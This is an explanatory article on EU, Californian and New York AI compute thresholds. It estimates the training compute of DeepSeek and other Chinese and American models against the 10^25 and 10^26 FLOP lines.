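# Chinese frontier AI models and the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP regulatory thresholds

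## What are the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds, and what do they trigger?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law gives the developer of an artificial intelligence model extra duties. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, while California and New York chose 10^26. Lawmakers in all three places wanted to regulate only the most capable models, which they thought likely to pose the gravest risks. The Chinese company DeepSeek complicated that plan in December 2024 when it released DeepSeek-V3, a strong model whose training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. Critics have since argued that the thresholds burden American developers while sparing Chinese rivals of similar ability.

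### What the laws count

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes an enormous number of them. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and each error leads to small adjustments in its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, written in FLOP. Engineers also rate chips in operations per second, which has a confusingly similar abbreviation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes a chip's rating the car's speed. The legal thresholds apply only to the total, so a small cluster of chips that runs for a year is treated the same as a large one that reaches the same total in a month.

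A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, for some years the standard chip for AI work, would take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the first run would cost about $14 million and the second about $140 million. These rough estimates assume that a developer gets 40 percent of the H100's maximum speed, which is about 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual in training. The whole cluster would then perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second.

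The number of models above each threshold differs even more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cited estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and only two above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the lower threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148), which would shrink the difference from fifteenfold to about twofold. They point out that the laws could cover fewer models than these counts, because neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to models trained and released only elsewhere, for instance in China. The laws could also cover more, because the rules may reach companies that modify another developer's model.

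### Why legislators chose compute

Regulators who want to single out dangerous models can set a threshold for training compute, which a developer can calculate before training from the planned size of the network and amount of training text. If the law relied on testing models instead, the developer would learn whether it applied only after the model was finished. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that outsiders can verify the compute figure after training, and that computation on this scale is so expensive that a high threshold automatically excludes universities and small companies.

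The thresholds make sense only if training compute is related to a model's ability. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and parameters together. Particular skills improve less smoothly. For example, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute therefore predicts a model's general ability fairly well, but it is a poor guide to which specific skills the model will have.

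The forecast also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. The same article cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute every nine months, or a factor of sixteen over three years. If that pace held, a level of ability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below both the European and American thresholds. The article therefore recommends using thresholds only as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the threshold regimes he surveyed attach no duty to inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer its users, although developers can also increase a model's ability at that stage by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times.

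Both thresholds date from 2023. Kumar and Manning estimate that the largest training run that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 was therefore below the training compute of the strongest models at the time, while 10^26 was above that of every existing model and would apply only to later ones.

### The rules side by side

The table compares three laws and two abandoned federal measures. Its main sources are the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the text of California's statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

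| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | Computation meant to raise capability before release, including synthetic data generation | Evaluations, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
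| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours, a filed disclosure statement and fees | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
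| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Training operations | Reports to the federal government | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 operations | Training operations | Export licence for the parameters of closed models | Those of export-control law | Rescission announced in May 2025 |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on model developers for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 51 presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

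The EU's count of training compute includes pre-training (the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text), later fine-tuning, and generating artificial training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. A model listed just under 10^25 FLOP in a public database may therefore exceed the threshold under EU law.

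Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the models against theft and misuse, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. It can also demand technical documents and order corrective measures, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

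The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began enforcement on 24 August 2026 by sending its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their special duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies before the regulator.

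The EU has kept its 10^25 threshold so far, though under some pressure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, makes that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the figure in force in September.

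The timetable for systemic-risk models has not changed either, although the EU did postpone other parts of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the rules on high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses or built into regulated products) to December 2027 and August 2028. The recitals that explain the regulation's changes include no change to the 10^25 threshold.

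### California

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets thresholds for both training compute and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) count towards the total. The text does not list synthetic data generation, which the EU includes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

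Crossing the compute threshold alone triggers few obligations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report dangers. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight,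 or a model's escape from control.

Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. They must write and publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect the model's parameters from theft. They must review it every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Their transparency reports must also summarise the risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. The law leaves the framework's content largely to the company. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that it prescribes no particular standards or methods but requires the company to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General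 can seek fines, and only against large frontier developers.

Earlier drafts went further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed coverage of models below the compute threshold. In the statute's opening findings, they acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

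The law took effect at the start of 2026, a little over three months after Governor Newsom signed it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These were two of the reasons for using compute as the measure. The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but the legislature kept that decision for itself.

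### New York

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite parts of it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text copies California's definitions almost word for word. Before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act defined large developers by compute rather than revenue and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

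New York remains somewhat stricter than California. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it has happened or having good reason to believe it has. To develop or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement listing its significant owners and renew it at least every two years. It must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses the broad authority the act gives to the state's Department of Financial Services, whose new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. The act's requirements do not apply until January 2027.

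### The federal measures

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to report to the federal government. This was the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

In January 2025, the Biden administration also used the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule meant to keep advanced chips and models away from China and to ration them for much of the world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 10^26 FLOP as the rule's definition of the frontier, an order of magnitude beyond the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The rule required a company to get a licence to export the parameters of a model above the threshold, unless it had published them for anyone to download. CSIS warned that this exemption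 would push countries towards open models, a field in which DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were already strong. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but an act of Congress could displace SB 53, which provides that it yields to federal law wherever federal law preempts it.

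Under the surviving rules, a company that offers Europeans a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has the full set of European duties and none in California. At 2 × 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in revenue, California would also require a short transparency report and incident reporting. California would require a safety framework, and could fine the company, only once its revenue passed $500 million.

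### The objection, step by step

The complaint that these thresholds favour Chinese developers sounds like a single claim. It is really a chain of five:

1. The leading Chinese models used less training compute than the thresholds.
2. The leading American models used more.
3. The Chinese and American models have similar capabilities.
4. The duties above the thresholds cost enough to matter in competition.
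5. The threshold itself causes the unequal treatment, and not something else, such as the revenue line or the difficulty of enforcing a law against a company in China.

The following sections test each claim. The argument depends on all of them, and the answers may differ between Europe and the American states, since a model can fall above 10^25 but below 10^26. If the Chinese models are clearly weaker, the thresholds are working as intended, because legislators meant to exempt weaker models. If compliance costs little, the inequality is real but matters little. And if Chinese developers escape the rules mainly because no court or regulator can reach them, lowering the thresholds would add legal duties but change nothing in practice.

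## How much compute did training DeepSeek-V3 take?

DeepSeek published enough detail about DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to calculate its training compute in two ways. One uses the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, and the other uses the hours that chips spent training it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act describe both methods. Developers may use either if the result is accurate to within 30 percent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

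### Counting from the model and its text

The architecture method uses the formula C ≈ 6ND. C is the training compute, N the number of parameters that the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D the number of tokens in the training text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives N as 37 billion and D as 14.8 trillion:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

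The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. To make its prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards from the error, which takes four more operations: a multiplication and an addition to find how the parameter should change, and another of each to carry the error back to the previous layer. The research group Epoch AI counts the operations the same way in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and rounds the total to 3 × 10^24.

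DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only a minority of them to process any given token. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into small sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. The remaining 248 do no computation for that token, so they don't add to the training compute. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the European threshold.

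*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from DeepSeek, puts the training compute at 250 billion operations per token. A conventional model with only 72 billion parameters needs 394 billion, because it uses all of its parameters for every token.

The figure of 250 billion is higher than 222 billion (6 × 37 billion) because it includes attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in the passage. The compute used for attention depends on the length of the passage, which is not in the formula. Including attention raises the estimate for pre-training to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers often leave it out because it is small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, also uses six times the active parameters and estimates that the omitted attention is about 2 percent of the total for its own model.

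### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by 3,600 to get chip-seconds, then by the chip's peak speed, and then by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the training run achieved. It requires no knowledge of the model. Utilisation is always well below 100 percent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 10^10 GPU-seconds, on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, the usual precision for training, so at full speed the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The two methods therefore agree if utilisation was 33 percent.

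A more exact comparison excludes the 124,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on later stages of training and includes the compute used for attention. The required utilisation is then 39 percent, close to the 38.9 percent that Zhao and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s.

All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. There is also some outside evidence. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Nvidia's engineers ran the DeepSeek-V3 design on 1,024 H100s and processed 1,412 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million chip-hours, about 9 percent more than the 2.66 million that DeepSeek reported for pre-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training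 compute and gets similar totals of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours.

A utilisation of 33 to 39 percent is plausible because DeepSeek ran most of its matrix multiplications, the bulk of the work, at 8-bit precision, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on H800s, and the developers of Beam reached 21 percent on newer chips. Epoch AI measured DeepSeek's run against an 8-bit peak, got only about 23 percent, and concluded that the puzzle was why the training took so many chip-hours, rather than so few.

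### How far the estimate is from the thresholds

The estimated compute for training DeepSeek-V3 is about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws. With attention included, the estimate would still have to be too low by a factor of 2.7 for the model to cross the EU threshold, and by a factor of 27 to cross the American one.

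Errors of that size could hardly come from the arithmetic, so DeepSeek would have to have misreported its inputs. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but outsiders cannot check how much text it was trained on. To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have needed about 40 trillion tokens instead of the reported 14.8 trillion, and it would have had to understate its chip-hours to match. At the speed Zhao and colleagues reported, the cluster would have taken five months to process that much text, instead of 54 days, and four years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

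### What R1, V3.1 and V3.2 added

DeepSeek built several later models on DeepSeek-V3, and both the European and the American laws count further training towards the total. The best known is R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 H800-hours of additional work: 101,000 for reinforcement learning on a preliminary version called R1-Zero, 5,000 for producing fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The sum is about 5 percent of the hours for DeepSeek-V3 and excludes trial runs with a smaller model on older chips.

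If the chips had performed as many operations per hour as in pre-training, R1 would have added 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers for the model to learn from, and Denain and Wu assume a much lower utilisation for it than for pre-training.

Before DeepSeek disclosed these hours, Epoch AI had estimated that the first phase of reinforcement learning alone took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the chips could have performed in 101,000 hours at full 16-bit speed. Epoch AI had to guess how many questions DeepSeek used in each training step, and warned that this could make its estimate too high by a factor of two.

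Later versions added more compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes continued pre-training of the previous version, V3.1, on 946 billion tokens. It puts the compute budget for post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) at more than 10 percent of the compute used for pre-training. The table shows the total compute behind V3.2, including attention, on the assumption that V3.1's own continued pre-training was as large as V3.2's.

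| Stage | Basis for the estimate | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| V3 later stages | 124,000 chip-hours | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| V3.1 continued pre-training | Assumed equal to V3.2's | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| V3.2 continued pre-training | 946 billion tokens | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| V3.2 post-training | More than 10% of pre-training cost | 0.4 × 10^24 or more |
| Total for V3.2 | | About 4.7 × 10^24 |

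This puts V3.2 at a little under half the European threshold and about a twentieth of the American one. Post-training is the least certain entry, since "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, but it would have needed about one and a half times as much compute as the original pre-training to bring the total to 10^25. DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, and used their answers as training data for V3.2. If its post-training budget excludes that work, the EU's count might be somewhat higher.

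### The $5.6 million figure

The most widely quoted number about DeepSeek-V3 is its training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training accounts for $5.33 million, extending the length of text the model can handle for $0.24 million, and post-training for $0.01 million.

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. A sum based only on rented chip-hours also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

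The missing research compute probably cost several times as much as the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range and its final run cost $5.6 million, it spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on research and development compute in total. This estimate is loose because the shares cover all the models a company released over about a year.

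Some prominent people in Silicon Valley doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water*. They were skeptical partly because the model seemed too good for so little compute. It clearly outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better algorithms and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

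Doubts about DeepSeek's total spending do not by themselves change the estimate of training compute, which is what counts toward the thresholds. Even if DeepSeek owned far more than 2,048 H800s and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens would still take 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The rental price doesn't affect the count either. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Undisclosed chips would matter if DeepSeek had used them to train the model on more text than it reported, and could matter under EU law if it had used them to generate synthetic training data.

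### Estimating compute from test scores

These calculations require a developer to disclose either the size of its model and training text or its chip-hours. Large AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). For some models without these disclosures, Epoch AI estimates the compute from scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

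This is possible because scores tend to rise with compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute beyond 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*. At that rate, a four-point difference corresponds to slightly more than a doubling of compute, so a small change in a score, whatever its cause, can change the estimate a lot.

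For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates scores to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It includes only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, since older models needed more compute to reach the same score. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median of these estimates. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use while answering.

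To test the method, Epoch AI left out one known model at a time and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of that size matters little for a model far from a threshold, but it can easily put a closer one on the wrong side. For example, the method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the European threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

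The error was even larger for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V3. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model had used only 1.0 × 10^24. The method overestimates compute for models that get unusually good scores from little compute, so it is least reliable for the efficient models at the centre of the dispute. It can also underestimate compute, as it did for the largest Llama 3 model, which it put at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP but which used 3.8 × 10^25.

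If DeepSeek had disclosed nothing about how it trained DeepSeek-V3, an estimate of the model's training compute based on benchmark scores would probably have been about ten times too high, and well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

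Guesses about the compute used for American models can also be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, IT之家 reported.

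## Which Chinese and American models fall below each threshold?

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP comes closer to separating Chinese and American models than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP does. Nearly every leading American model since GPT-4 has taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, while most Chinese models with published figures took less. No known Chinese model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 don't either.

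### The models compared

Where a developer has published both active parameters and training tokens, the FLOP figure in the table below is six times the parameters times the tokens, as for DeepSeek-V3. These figures are slightly low because the formula leaves out attention and post-training. Most of the other figures come from Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, and the table includes those ratings. "Between" means above the European threshold and below the American one, and a dash marks a figure that is unpublished or uncertain.

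| Model | Origin | Date | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Confidence | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4 | China | Jan 2024 | – | – | 1.2 × 10^25 | High | Between |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | Aug 2024 | – | – | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low | Between |
| Doubao-pro | China | 2024 | – | – | 2.5 × 10^25 | High | Between |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | Dec 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | High | Below both |
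| Pangu Ultra | China | Apr 2025 | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | High | Between |
| Qwen3-235B | China | Apr 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | High | Below both |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | Jun 2025 | 47 billion | – | – | – | Unclear at 10^25 |
| MiniMax-M2 | China | Oct 2025 | 10 billion | – | – | – | Below both |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | Jan 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | High | Below both |
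| GLM-5 | China | Feb 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | High | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | High | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | High | At the 10^25 line |
| GPT-4 | US | Mar 2023 | – | – | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low | Between |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | US | Dec 2023 | – | – | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low | Between |
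| Llama 3.1 405B | US | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | High | Between |
| Grok-3 | US | Feb 2025 | – | – | 4.6 × 10^26 | High | Above both |
| GPT-4.5 | US | Feb 2025 | – | – | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low | Between |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | Mar 2025 | – | – | More than 10^25 | Speculative | Unclear at 10^26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | US | May 2025 | – | – | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Between |
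| Claude Opus 4 | US | May 2025 | – | – | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Unclear at 10^26 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | US | 2026 | – | – | Less than 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Below 10^26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | 2026 | – | – | – | Outside guess | Probably above both |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | US | Nov 2026 | – | – | – | – | Unclear at 10^26 |

The parameter and token counts for Qwen3, Kimi, GLM-5, MiniMax and ERNIE come from what their developers (Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Baidu) published with the models. The token count for Kimi K2.5 includes the 15.5 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2, because Moonshot built K2.5 on that model. Newer versions may have higher totals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its two V4 models, already treats Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 as the leading open models.

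The evidence is better for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On Epoch AI's list, three of the four Chinese estimates are high-precision, compared with six of the 26 American ones. None of those six is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It places them above 10^25 FLOP because they perform at least as well as models it counts as above that threshold and because their developers had enough chips.

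This uncertainty hardly matters at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because most of the estimates for American models are two to six times that figure. Some of the estimates also have independent support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on rented H100s, so $30 million would pay for about 2 × 10^25. This is less than Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 but well above the threshold.

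American developers also have models below 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B is certainly below it, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models (o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini) probably are too. At this threshold, the two countries differ in their strongest models.

### Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP

Several Chinese developers have crossed the European threshold, although DeepSeek became famous for staying under it. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, crossed it with GLM-4 in January 2024, eleven months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. ByteDance followed with Doubao-pro, and Huawei with Pangu Ultra, which it trained on its own Ascend chips.

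GLM-4-Plus is the least certain of the four Chinese entries because Epoch AI inferred its compute from benchmark scores. The same method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute by a factor of 4.6, and an overestimate by a factor of 3.6 would mean GLM-4-Plus could be below the 10^25 threshold. The other three estimates are based on parameter counts and the amount of training text. Pangu Ultra is the closest to the threshold, at 7 percent above it (6 × 135 billion parameters × 13.2 trillion tokens = 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP).

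Epoch AI may have missed some Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips for large-scale training, but ByteDance was the only Chinese company in that group. For other Chinese developers, it mainly checked models that outscored those known to be just under the threshold on two China-focused leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena. Another 22 models worldwide are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they are above it. They include two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance.

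Many of the later Chinese models took less compute to train than these early ones. GLM-5 took 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half as much as GLM-4 two years earlier. A large part of the reason is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion at a time, while Pangu Ultra uses all of its 135 billion.

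Even without a token count, the number of active parameters can sometimes show whether a model is above or below a threshold. MiniMax-M2 has 10 billion active parameters, so it would have needed 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as many as any other model in the table used. It is therefore almost certainly below the threshold. ERNIE 4.5 is harder to place because its largest version, with 47 billion active parameters, would have reached 10^25 FLOP with about 35 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Alibaba used for Qwen3.

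GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 all fall below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For them to reach it, post-training would have to add 46 percent to GLM-5's pre-training compute, about 70 percent to Kimi K2.5's, and more than 100 percent to Qwen3's.

No Chinese model on Epoch AI's list comes close to the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The highest estimate, which is uncertain, puts GLM-4-Plus at about a third of the threshold, and no newer model with a published figure exceeds the threshold. A closed model could have crossed it without outsiders knowing. ByteDance is the most likely developer to have trained such a model, since Doubao-pro was already at a quarter of the threshold in 2024.

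### DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the European line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the European threshold that its position depends on what one counts. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is 3 percent below 10^25. Slightly more than another trillion tokens of training would have brought it to the threshold. Rounding in the published figures can't make up the difference by itself, because the highest values the rounded numbers allow, 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, give a total of 9.95 × 10^24.

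Post-training very probably brings V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training falls short by about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 percent, and DeepSeek has used a larger share than that for post-training before. R1 added about 5 percent to the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a post-training compute budget of more than 10 percent of that for pre-training. V4-Pro would reach 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP if post-training added 5 percent, and 1.07 × 10^25 if it added 10 percent.

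The procedure for V4 gives no reason to expect a smaller share. *DeepSeek-V4* says it largely follows V3.2's. DeepSeek again trained separate specialist models first, including some with different settings for how long to reason. But it replaced V3.2's final round of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a single model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' predictions for them.

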